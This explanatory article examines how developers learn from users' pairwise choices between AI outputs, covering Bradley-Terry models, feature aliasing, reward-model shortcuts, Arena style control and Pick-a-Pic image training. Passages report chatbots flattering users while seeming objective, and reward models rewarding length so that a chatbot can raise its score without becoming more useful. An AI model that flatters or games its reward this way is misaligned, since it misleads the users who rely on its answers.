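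Users' requests are also evidence of what they want. People often tell a chatbot to be brief, to use bullet points or to be kind about a first novel, and a choice that fits such a request is probably deliberate. Hardly anyone asks for confidently stated mistakes. Flattery is harder to classify because some people want reassurance, though they may not want it disguised as an impartial opinion. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the endorsing AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

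In some cases, a later follow-up would show whether the answer a user preferred also worked. A product could ask on the same day which of two answers about removing a stain looks better, and ask a week later whether the stain came out. Most questions have no such check, and few casual users would respond to one.

None of these tests is enough when a choice harms somebody else. A person could know that a chatbot was flattering them, enjoy it, and still choose it after a week's reflection, and that choice would match their considered preferences. But in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the other person in the quarrel became less likely to get an apology, and they had no say in the choice.

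## Why is it hard to tell which feature of an output was preferred?

Two outputs rarely differ in only one feature. An answer that flatters the user may also be longer, warmer and less accurate than the alternative, and the user judges all of these differences with a single choice.

### One choice, several features

Suppose a developer could score every answer about the wine stain on accuracy, length and warmth. Each user puts a weight on each feature, and an answer's total score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. In the Bradley-Terry model, the choice then depends on the gap between the two totals:

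```
gap = w · (f_A − f_B)
    = w_accuracy × (difference in accuracy)
    + w_length   × (difference in length)
    + w_warmth   × (difference in warmth)

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(gap)
```

Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 1.0, length 0.5 and warmth 0.8. Answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B, but B is one unit longer and one unit warmer. A's weighted score minus B's is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Under a logistic choice model, the user picks A only about 43% of the time, even though accuracy has the largest weight.

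One click on B is weak evidence that the gap is negative. A million clicks on the same pair would pin the gap down to −0.3, but many sets of weights produce that number:

| Accuracy | Length | Warmth | Gap | Picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 43% |

The user in the third row doesn't care about accuracy, while the user in the fourth row cares about it a great deal. To tell them apart, the developer needs pairs that differ in other ways, such as two answers that are equally long and equally warm, but only one is accurate.

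The weights may also change from one question to the next. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of model but lets the relevant features and their weights depend on the prompt and the two answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal creative writing. If length has a weight of 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the pooled choices between long and short answers split evenly. A developer who fits one weight for all prompts would get zero and might conclude that nobody cares about length.

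### Features that always occur together

Now suppose that whenever one of the chatbot's answers is longer, it is also warmer by the same amount. One more unit of both adds 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 to the score. The developer can learn the weight on accuracy and the sum of the other two weights, but not how to divide the 1.3 between length and warmth. Weights of 0.5 and 0.8 fit every recorded choice, and so do 1.3 and 0, or 2.3 and −1.0.

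How the credit is divided between length and warmth matters once training separates the two. To this user, a long, cold answer is worth 0.5 points more than a short, cold one. A reward model that gives all the credit to length would put the difference at 1.3 points, and the chatbot could raise its score by that much by making its answers longer but no warmer.

Researchers who design surveys call such features "aliased". *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes an earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration in which people read a news story about an immigrant. To change his apparent ethnicity, the researchers changed his face, name and country of origin together. They could measure the combined effect of these changes, but could not tell which of them influenced readers.

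### When many choices do solve the problem

Conjoint analysis, which market researchers have used since the 1970s, avoids aliasing by varying the features independently. Hainmueller and colleagues asked 311 people to choose between two invented presidential candidates in each of six pairs. They drew each candidate's age, religion, education, profession, income, ethnicity, gender and military record at random. These eight attributes allow 186,624 different candidates, and the participants judged fewer than 3,500 of them.

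The researchers could estimate the effect of military service without showing every combination, by comparing how often people chose candidates who had served with how often they chose candidates who hadn't. Because they assigned military service at random, the two groups of candidates were alike on average in everything else. Hainmueller and colleagues call the difference an average marginal component effect, and estimating it requires no theory of how people weigh one attribute against another.

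The same method would work on the wine-stain answers if the developer could toss a coin for each feature of each answer. With the weights from the first example, the user would choose answers at these rates:

| Feature | Weight | Chosen with it | Chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 61% | 39% |
| Length | 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| Warmth | 0.8 | 58% | 42% |

After 1,000 choices, each difference between the last two columns has a standard error of about 2 points. That is small enough to show that accuracy matters more than length, but it leaves doubt about whether accuracy or warmth matters more. No single choice reveals the user's reason, but across many choices the other features favour each side equally often, so their effects average out.

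These effects still depend on the mix of options that people see. If users value warmth only in accurate answers, its average effect will be larger when more of the answers are accurate. Researchers also cannot measure the effect of a combination they never show. In a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues left out profiles of research scientists without a college education because that combination was too unrealistic to judge.

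### How a reward model learns a shortcut

The features of a chatbot's answers aren't assigned at random. One model often writes both answers, and its habits make certain features occur together. The task links other features. For example, an answer that warns about bleach is longer because of the warning. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers are rarely succinct, and that questions about work tend to get formal replies.

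A conjoint researcher also starts with a list of the features that vary. No such list exists for a page of text or a picture, so the reward model has to find the relevant features in the raw output. In the example above, if a developer measures accuracy and length but overlooks warmth, length will get the full weight of 1.3. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

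A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that users don't value at all. Suppose users always pick the more accurate answer, and that answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. If the reward model can measure length perfectly but identifies the more accurate answer only 80% of the time, length will predict the choices better than its estimate of accuracy. The reward model will then score long answers highly, even though length never influenced anyone's choice.

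*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) simulates this situation using labels that depend only on an output's quality. An irrelevant feature can become a shortcut in the training data either by rising and falling with overall quality or by being correlated with the features that determine quality. The test data reverse or remove both links, so a reward model that relies on the shortcut will do worse.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage on real text with artificial preferences. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They decided which answer in each pair was better by giving truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and instruction-following a weight of 3/4, then trained reward models on the text and the verdicts alone. The training sets differed in how strongly the two features were correlated. The table shows how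 often the reward models picked the right answer in new pairs, first with the same correlation as in training and then with a negative one:

| Correlation in training | Same correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem. About half of the final 10-point gap was present even with no correlation in the training data, so the negatively correlated pairs were also harder for other reasons. The rest of the gap grew steadily with the correlation. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by using the dataset unchanged.

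### How many choices would be enough?

A mathematical bound shows what more data can achieve. In the setting of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, the score is a weighted sum of known features and all choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same weights. If w is the true list of weights and ŵ is the estimate that best fits n choices, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

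```
√( average over recorded pairs of [ (ŵ − w) · (f_A − f_B) ]² )
      ≤  C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )
```

Here d is the number of features. C is larger when the scores can lie further apart, because nearly unanimous choices give little information about the exact size of the gap between two scores. Halving the bound takes four times as many choices, and keeping it the same with twice as many features takes about twice as many.

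The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted gap between two outputs like those in the log, not the error in the weights. Suppose length and warmth always occur together, and their true weights are 0.5 and 0.8. Estimating them as 1.3 and 0 makes the prediction error zero, although both weights are wrong by 0.8. The bound guarantees good weights only if the recorded pairs vary in every combination of features, including some pairs in which length rises and warmth falls.

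*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) gives an upper bound on the error in the weights themselves, for choices between two or more options. The bound is tight for combinations of weights that the choices give information about, and loose for the others.

When the differences in two features are imperfectly correlated, the weight of each feature can still be estimated, but doing so takes more choices. By a standard approximation, a correlation of ρ multiplies the number of choices needed for the same precision by 1/(1 − ρ²), compared with no correlation. That is about 1.6 times as many choices for a correlation of 0.6, 5 times for 0.9 and 50 times for 0.99.

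A company with millions of users could manage even the last of these. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise attribute their result to a shortage of informative data, which unlimited data would fix. But more data solves the problem only if the list of features is right, and it doesn't help with combinations of features that the chatbot never produces.

Good predictions on the recorded pairs don't guarantee a good chatbot either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible outputs in which always picking the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many choices the developer collects. In their example, the developer can solve the problem by subtracting more from the scores of outputs that the data cover poorly. They see this as a theoretical reason for the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during RLHF.

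### Users who write their own questions

When users judge answers to their own questions, it is hard to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of who asked. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and are happier with answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that jargon suits specialised medical questions, and a worried patient who asked such a question would then get an answer meant for a doctor.

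Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Crowd workers judged which answer was more helpful in one part of the dataset and which was less harmful in the other. The questions also differ, since many in the second part are attempts to draw out harmful answers. The researchers used a version with artificial labels added, so that every pair of answers had a verdict by both standards. They then varied how closely the standard matched the type of question in training.

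When the match was perfect, the reward models did well on new examples of the familiar combinations. On unfamiliar ones, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to a harmful question, they all scored just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of the unfamiliar combinations. These reward models were given the standard behind each choice, whereas a developer rarely knows what a casual user was trying to achieve.

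### What pooled choices add up to

The standard reward model gives each output one score for everybody, so it has to combine the preferences of people who give features different weights. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, which can include a user's identity, mood or purpose. They prove that with unlimited data, in which every pair of outputs appears equally often, the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda count, which is each output's average share of the votes against all the others.

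The rule can give surprising results. Suppose the chatbot has a short, a detailed and a rambling answer to the question about the jumper. Sixty per cent of users want brevity and rank them in that order. The other 40% want as much information as possible without the rambling, so they put the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the short one last. If everyone chooses consistently, the votes are:

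| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Short against detailed | Short wins 60% to 40% |
| Short against rambling | Short wins 60% to 40% |
| Detailed against rambling | Detailed wins 100% to 0% |

Users prefer the short answer to each of the other two, choosing it 60% of the time on average. They choose the detailed answer 70% of the time on average, because it easily beats the rambling one, and the fitted Bradley-Terry model scores it about 0.3 points above the short answer. The reward model therefore predicts that users will prefer the detailed answer to the short one, although they choose the short one in 60% of direct comparisons. Without the rambling answer in the data, the short answer would score higher than the detailed one.

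Users could gain by voting insincerely. If the people who want brevity all voted for the rambling answer over the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 40% and the short one would win. Casual users have little reason to plan this, but an organised group might.

Pooling users' choices can also let a majority with a mild preference override a minority with much more at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-advice chatbot come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

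Pooled scores usually rank outputs by average satisfaction if individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every output, and independently from one output to another. In general, though, no method can recover that ranking from pairwise choices with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

The researchers also looked for the effects of pooling in HH-RLHF by training reward models on its helpfulness judgements, on its harmlessness judgements, and on both together without labels to distinguish them. On jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52% of cases, the harmlessness model in 4% and the pooled model in 25%. On ordinary questions, the pooled model scored the more helpful answer higher 68% of the time, against 73% for the helpfulness model, so it did worse than a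 specialist at each task. The raters here were following different instructions, which probably divides them more sharply than taste divides casual users.

Pairwise choices can also hide how tastes are divided. For example, half of one group of users might rank a short, a medium and a long answer from shortest to longest, and the other half from longest to shortest. In a second group, all six possible rankings might be equally common. Every pairwise vote would be a tie in both groups. If users instead picked the best of the three, the medium answer would get no votes in the first group and a third of them in the second. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that pairwise choices cannot show whether people who like one output also tend to like another, while choices of the best of three can.

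### Twenty people, the same 600 pairs

In Peng and colleagues' study of AI-generated app screens, all 20 participants judged the same 600 pairs, so their tastes can be compared directly. They were students and professionals with some design experience, and they were paid by the hour, so carelessness is a less likely explanation for their disagreements than it would be with casual users.

Two participants picked the same screen only 62% of the time on average. Agreement was highest on forms, at 72%, and fell to between 54% and 57% on media players, camera screens and some other types. The researchers suggest that people agree more when a screen has a clear structure and one obvious main action.

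Thirteen participants came back to explain their choices on the 106 most contested pairs, where the group had split 10 to 10 or 11 to 9. They could also change their choices, but kept 93% of them. They would have changed far more if they had been guessing at random. However, they could see their original choices, which may have encouraged them to keep them.

Participants' explanations suggest that they differed in whether a feature counted for or against an output, and in how much it counted. Some wanted dark screens and others light ones. Two people who both liked images could still disagree because one cared more about readability and the other about visual polish. These priorities were fairly stable across different screens. When the researchers split the material in half at random, participants' scores for readability against polish had a typical correlation of 0.92 between the halves,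 compared with only 0.53 for light against dark themes. These figures are based on the reasons people wrote for their choices, which may not be what caused those choices.

A few choices revealed little about an individual's weights. The researchers built a system that predicts a new person's choices from those of earlier participants, giving more influence to people with similar tastes. It was right 61.1% of the time with no information about the new person, and 62.1% of the time after eight choices picked to be as informative as possible.

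People's descriptions of their taste were also incomplete. In a later test with 12 new users, some who said they liked minimal screens chose crowded ones when the extra information made browsing easier.

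## What helps to tell the features apart?

People's own descriptions of their taste are unreliable, so researchers use other methods to find the features behind a choice. They can adjust the statistics, show people more revealing pairs, search existing choices for features that nobody listed, or ask people for more information than a click provides.

### Adding style to the formula

Arena calls its statistical correction style control. The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). (The group behind Arena has published as LMSYS, LMArena and Arena.) The ordinary ranking gives each model one score. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

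```
P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid( β_A − β_B + γ · z )

z = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B),  normalised
```

Here β_A and β_B are the scores of the models that wrote the answers, z lists the style differences, and γ lists the weight on each. Dividing by the sum makes the differences relative, so an extra 20 tokens (words or word fragments) count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but for very little between answers of 500 and 520. The regression can estimate β and γ together because the same model writes long answers to some questions and short ones to others.

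In LMSYS's results, the weights depend on which features the formula includes:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Leaving out length more than triples the weight on lists. This is omitted-variable bias in real votes, since long answers tend to contain lists.

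Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. A 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.20 in log-odds, but the extra length accounts for 0.249. The formula therefore predicts that A would win 49% of the time if the answers were equally long. Corrections like this moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

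Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies the same method to people who are closer to casual users. Registered users of a chat application were occasionally shown two answers side by side and could skip the comparison. About 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. After Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. Users also tended to pick the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with more thorough work, but acknowledges that an unlisted feature could be the cause.

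The formula can correct only for the features it includes. If one model's answers are unusually warm and nobody measures warmth, any votes the warmth wins raise the model's score. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the formula. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The 2024 version of style control had not corrected for whatever those models gained or lost through tone.

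Arena found two more biases after it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

Style control can also remove credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps may make an answer both longer and better. Controlling for tone has the same problem. LMArena's example of a "very negative" tone is a reply to someone who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply bluntly and correctly calls the question nonsense. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials because its analysis of existing votes can't rule out such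 links between style and quality.

Using the correction in training is harder. Arena's formula gives each model a single score, which can't reflect the length of individual answers. A reward model reads the whole answer and can detect its length, so it may still reward length even if the developer adds a separate length term. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) instead builds a length penalty into DPO. The developer still has to decide how large the penalty should be, and the penalty doesn't correct for warmth.

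### Pairs that differ in one feature

A developer who controls which outputs users compare has less to correct afterwards. Suppose two answers about the wine stain give the same advice at the same length, but one is a unit warmer. If users' true weights are 0.5 for length and 0.8 for warmth, they will pick the warmer answer 69% of the time. If they cared only about length, they would pick it 50% of the time. With about 30 choices, the expected 69% would be two standard errors from an even split.

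Changing only one feature is difficult because, for example, a warmer answer usually needs a few more words. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model insert one error into each answer while changing as little else as possible. In one example, the edit removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted all users instead of only inactive ones. When people checked a sample, they found that 92% of the edited answers to hard technical questions were wrong, but only 59% of the edited pieces of creative writing were, perhaps because a swapped name or a reversed cause need not make a story worse.

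An AI judge picked the original over the edited version 97 to 99% of the time. When the stronger of two models had freely rewritten the faulty answers and only one of two rewrites had fixed the error, the judge picked the corrected one 55% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second set included only errors that the model had failed to fix without help, which made them harder to spot. The results are still consistent with the idea that unrelated changes make an important difference easier to miss.

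### Pairs chosen for what they reveal

Testing features one at a time is slow. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, instead chooses the comparisons that should reveal most about all the weights together. For a choice between two outputs, the information is:

```
information from one choice = p(1 − p) · d dᵀ
```

Here p is the chance of choosing A, d is the list of feature differences between A and B, and d dᵀ is the table of their products. If A is always one unit longer and one unit warmer, d is (1, 1), and the choices can only be used to estimate the sum of the two weights. If the developer replaces half of the pairs with ones where A is one unit longer but one unit colder, d is (1, −1) for those pairs, and 100 choices are enough to estimate each weight with a standard error of about 0.2.

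Schacht and colleagues use this idea to learn a person's taste in images. Their program selects the four strategies for writing image prompts whose results together should be most informative. At each of six steps, the user picks the best of the four images, and the prompts grow longer as the steps go on. The program then fits weights to the choices. It needs the weights to calculate p, so it starts by assuming that each image is equally likely to win.

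In one test, the language model GPT-4.1-mini simulated users by picking images that matched one of ten styles, such as noir or watercolour. The fitted weights predicted about 60% of its later choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed at about that level with as few as ten rounds of six choices, but fell when the program selected prompts at random. No people took part, and each simulated user had a single, clearly stated taste. The method also assumes that a score is a weighted sum of known features, so it can choose better questions about warmth only if the features capture warmth.

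Informative pairs can also be unhelpful to the person who sees them. To separate the effects of length and warmth, a chatbot must sometimes give long, cold answers to people who came for help. This is less of a problem on a page like Midjourney's, where raters aren't waiting for a picture of their own.

### Searching old choices for unlisted features

Some researchers start with the choices and use software to find candidate features. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to represent each difference with a few features from a larger set. A language model then writes a plain description of each feature, such as "refuses the request", from examples in which the feature is strong. A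 regression shows which features predict people's choices.

A small number of these features accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict across seven datasets. The features also showed how much preferences depend on the setting. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while HH-RLHF annotators tended to reject them. Arena voters often voted against refusals, even when the other answer was toxic. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the harmful examples they found this way, and report a 37% gain in safety after training, with no loss in general performance.

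*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to turn people's choices into written rules. A language model looks at pairs of outputs and proposes principles that could explain the choices, such as "select the more concise answer". The method groups similar principles, tests each against the data and keeps those that best match people's choices. A language model that follows the resulting list can reproduce many of the original choices, and the list is short enough for a developer to read and question.

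Both methods can find a feature that style control missed, but they can't separate features that always occur together. If every long answer in the log is also warm, the autoencoder may find a single "long and warm" feature, and principles about length and warmth will match the choices equally well. The descriptions can also be wrong, since a language model writes them after seeing only some of the examples.

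### Asking for more than a choice

Users or annotators can point to the part of an output that they like or dislike. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Zeqiu Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to mark passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or false, and to note missing information. The researchers trained separate reward models for different kinds of fault, then used them together in RLHF. The resulting model answered questions better than one trained on overall preferences. Changing the weights on the reward models also changed the answers, for example by making them shorter or more complete. But the annotators could mark only the kinds of fault on a set list, and this took far more effort than tapping a screen to choose between two outputs.

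Detailed labels don't always improve a reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared detailed and simple feedback on generated images, using both real and artificial preferences. Detailed feedback helped in controlled tests where the researchers knew which attributes determined the preference, but in some other settings it produced worse reward models for the same budget. Each detailed label costs more, so the developer gets fewer, and people may interpret a category such as "matches the prompt" differently from how the reward model uses it.

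In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 designers at Apple to judge AI-generated app screens in four ways: choosing the better of two screens, writing comments on a screen, drawing on it and adding notes, and editing it directly in design software. The designers spent about ten minutes on each method. The choice between two screens imitated the side-by-side prompts in chatbots.

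The researchers turned all of this feedback into preference pairs. For comments and sketches, a language model revised the screen as the designer had suggested, and the revised version became the winner. For direct edits, the designer's own version won. Six members of the research team then compared the two screens in a sample of pairs without knowing which was supposed to be better. The researchers also trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to improve a model that writes interface code:

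| Feedback | Examples | Agreement with designers | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of all the models tested |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | Little or no gain |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best of all the models tested |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Better than before training |

The choices produced nearly six times as many examples as the sketches, but the researchers agreed with the designers about as often as would be expected by chance. A later model trained with the sketch-based reward model beat GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, in the team's comparisons.

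An edit gives a clearer signal because most of the screen stays the same and a designer thought each change was worth making. But the comparison put the simple choices at a disadvantage, because an automatic filter had already removed the worst three quarters of the screens, which left many close pairs. The other three methods created a difference by deliberately improving one screen. The same six researchers also judged the finished models, with only about 27 comparisons for each pair of models. The standard error on each win rate is around 10 points, so the order of models with similar results is uncertain.

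Some casual users already edit what a chatbot gives them, though they won't spend ten minutes annotating a screen. Someone who shortens an email the chatbot drafted before sending it has made a before-and-after pair, but the developer gets that pair only if the user edits inside the product.

### Corrections written in conversation

Users also correct chatbots without being asked. If the owner of the jumper replies "that's for cotton, mine is wool", the developer learns exactly what was wrong. For *WildFeedback* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues searched real conversations for replies that showed dissatisfaction. They then built preference pairs in which the answer the user had complained about lost to a new one written with the user's wishes in mind. Models trained on about 20,000 such pairs did better on several standard tests and followed users' stated preferences more closely.

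Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reported less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Training on what users had said helped with short test questions but not with longer and more complex ones. When they had a large model rewrite answers with and without the user's feedback, a reward model gave higher scores to the answers written without it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the fault lies in this kind of evaluation. They extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations and kept those that would also apply to other users asking the same question. They would discard, for instance, a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Two models then rewrote 1,000 criticised answers, once with the feedback and once without. An AI checker decided whether each rewrite had dealt with the complaint. In cases where only the rewrite with feedback had done so, a second AI prompt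 asked the judge to pick the better of the two:

| Rewriting model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge picked the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

With the stronger model, the judge picked the uncorrected answer 63% of the time and called a tie the rest of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble recognising a correction it couldn't have made itself. They also found that rewrites without feedback changed the style more, which the judge seemed to favour. Much of the positive evidence in *WildFeedback* also came from AI judges, so its results may be unreliable for the same reason.

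These figures depend on the AI checker, and a human annotator often disagreed with it on real conversations. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some cases counted against the judge, the "corrected" answer may have been wrong. The checker also assessed whether a rewrite had addressed the user's feedback, which favored the rewrite whose author had seen that feedback.

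The tests with deliberately inserted errors are more reliable, because the researchers knew what was wrong and the checker's agreement with people was 0.81. In these tests, feedback explaining how to fix the error raised the share of successful rewrites by about 9 points for the stronger model and 32 for the weaker one. Feedback that said only that the answer was wrong, much like a thumbs-down, raised it by about 3 and 10 points, respectively.

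All of these gains came from giving a model feedback while it rewrote an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect training on such feedback to help too, but they didn't train any models on it.

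## Where has training on casual users' choices improved a model?

Several experiments have trained models on people's choices and reported an improvement, but they support different conclusions. They differ in whether the choices came from casual users, what the researchers compared the trained model with, and whether they measured improvement by anything other than the same kind of choice.

Cai and Li's gains, for example, came from simulated users, so they can't be used to answer the first question. The second matters because almost any further training changes a model. If researchers compare a trained model only with its earlier version, the improvement may come from longer training or better examples rather than users' preferences. The third matters because users who favour long answers will also favour a chatbot trained to write them, whether or not it has become more useful.

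### Images: Pick-a-Pic and PickScore

The longest public record of such training is for image generators. In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web app to collect users' choices, because only companies had large collections of them. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or called a tie. After each choice, the app replaced the rejected image with a new one, until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, this design produced more engagement and agreement than showing two images without a tie button, or four images at once.

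These people were close to casual users. They came through social media, received no pay, and judged pictures they had requested, although they knew their choices would go into a public dataset. They had to sign in with a Gmail or Discord account. The researchers banned people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app, and limited each user to 1,000 interactions, a cap they raised from time to time.

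By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts, or about 14 choices per prompt. The winning image stayed on the screen, so many consecutive pairs shared an image. Because of these repeated prompts and images, the choices were not fully independent, and the researchers gave less weight to each example from a heavily used prompt. Their experiments used an earlier, filtered version of the dataset with 583,747 training examples.

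Kirstain and colleagues trained a reward model called PickScore on these choices. They started from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, and adjusted it until the gap between two pictures' scores predicted which one users chose. They treated a tie as half a vote for each picture. They then tested how well PickScore and several alternatives predicted choices on 500 new prompts, with half a point when only the user or only the predictor called a tie:

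| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 56.8% |
| An earlier model of visual appeal | 56.8% |
| CLIP before this training | 60.8% |
| People | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman", but the people it beat were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what each user had in mind when writing the prompt. With 500 examples, each figure also has a sampling error of about 2 points, so a lead of 2.5 points could be luck. The gain over the original CLIP is much larger and shows that the users' choices contained a pattern a model could learn.

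The researchers also tested whether PickScore could be used to select better pictures. For each of 100 prompts they generated 100 images, varying the random noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. People preferred the image PickScore scored highest to a random image from the same hundred 82% of the time, to a random image from the unaltered prompt 71% of the time, and to the image CLIP scored highest 71% of the time. The judges were not the users who had supplied the training data, which makes the test less circular, but they too were choosing between two pictures. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes gave a prettier picture a higher score than one that followed the prompt more closely.

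### Changing the image generator itself

PickScore chose among finished pictures and left the generator unchanged. Wallace, Dang and colleagues took the next step in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method called Diffusion-DPO. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and calculating the probability that it will produce any particular picture is impractical. Ordinary DPO needs that probability. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with the error the model makes when it tries to identify the noise in a picture:

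```
loss = − average over pairs of
       log sigmoid( βT · ( gain on chosen picture − gain on rejected picture ) )

gain = error of the reference model − error of the model in training
```

T is the number of noise-removal steps. The loss falls as the model improves more at removing noise from chosen pictures than from rejected ones, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL, then a leading open image generator, on about 851,000 pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Hired raters preferred the trained model's pictures to the original's about 70% of the time on one standard set of prompts and about 65% on another. The trained model also did better when raters judged visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt separately.

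This is the clearest published case of casual users' choices improving a generator. The labels came from people making pictures for their own reasons, and other people judged the results by answering a separate question about whether the picture matched the request. The comparison with the original model doesn't fully show how much the choices contributed, because training also exposed the generator to hundreds of thousands of new pictures.

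When a weak image generator improves after training on users' pairs, some of the improvement may come from the pictures themselves rather than from users' choices between them. *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) reports scores for two older generators trained on HPD v3, a newer collection of human comparisons. Ordinary supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate examples without comparing them, raised all five automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but lowered all five for the stronger Stable Diffusion XL. This is probably because the dataset's pictures were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own output but no better than Stable Diffusion XL's.

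The comparisons do seem to add some benefit for the stronger model, Stable Diffusion XL. The paper's method, which uses the preferences, raised the model's score on ImageReward, an automatic rating of pictures, from 0.74 to 1.05. But all five scores are automatic, and one of them, PickScore, was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic. The paper also trains on Pick-a-Pic, so using PickScore to measure improvement is close to testing the model on its own training data.

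### What came after Pick-a-Pic

Researchers still use Pick-a-Pic, although the generators that made its pictures are several years old. *FestDPO* (2026) uses 851,293 pairs from the second version. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes the 631 users with the most pairs in the first version, sets aside 50 pairs from each, and fits a personal reward to each user's remaining pairs. This tests whether a model can predict an individual's taste, which pooled training ignores, but it doesn't show that the person would get better pictures.

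Much recent work trains a reward model on human judgements and then uses it to train the generator, as RLHF does for chatbots. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues describe this approach as central to recent progress. Developers can reuse each human judgement many times on new pictures, but the training is less directly based on what users chose. Wang and colleagues found that one popular reward model led the generator towards oversaturated pictures and another towards unnaturally dark ones, so they used win rates as rewards instead of scores.

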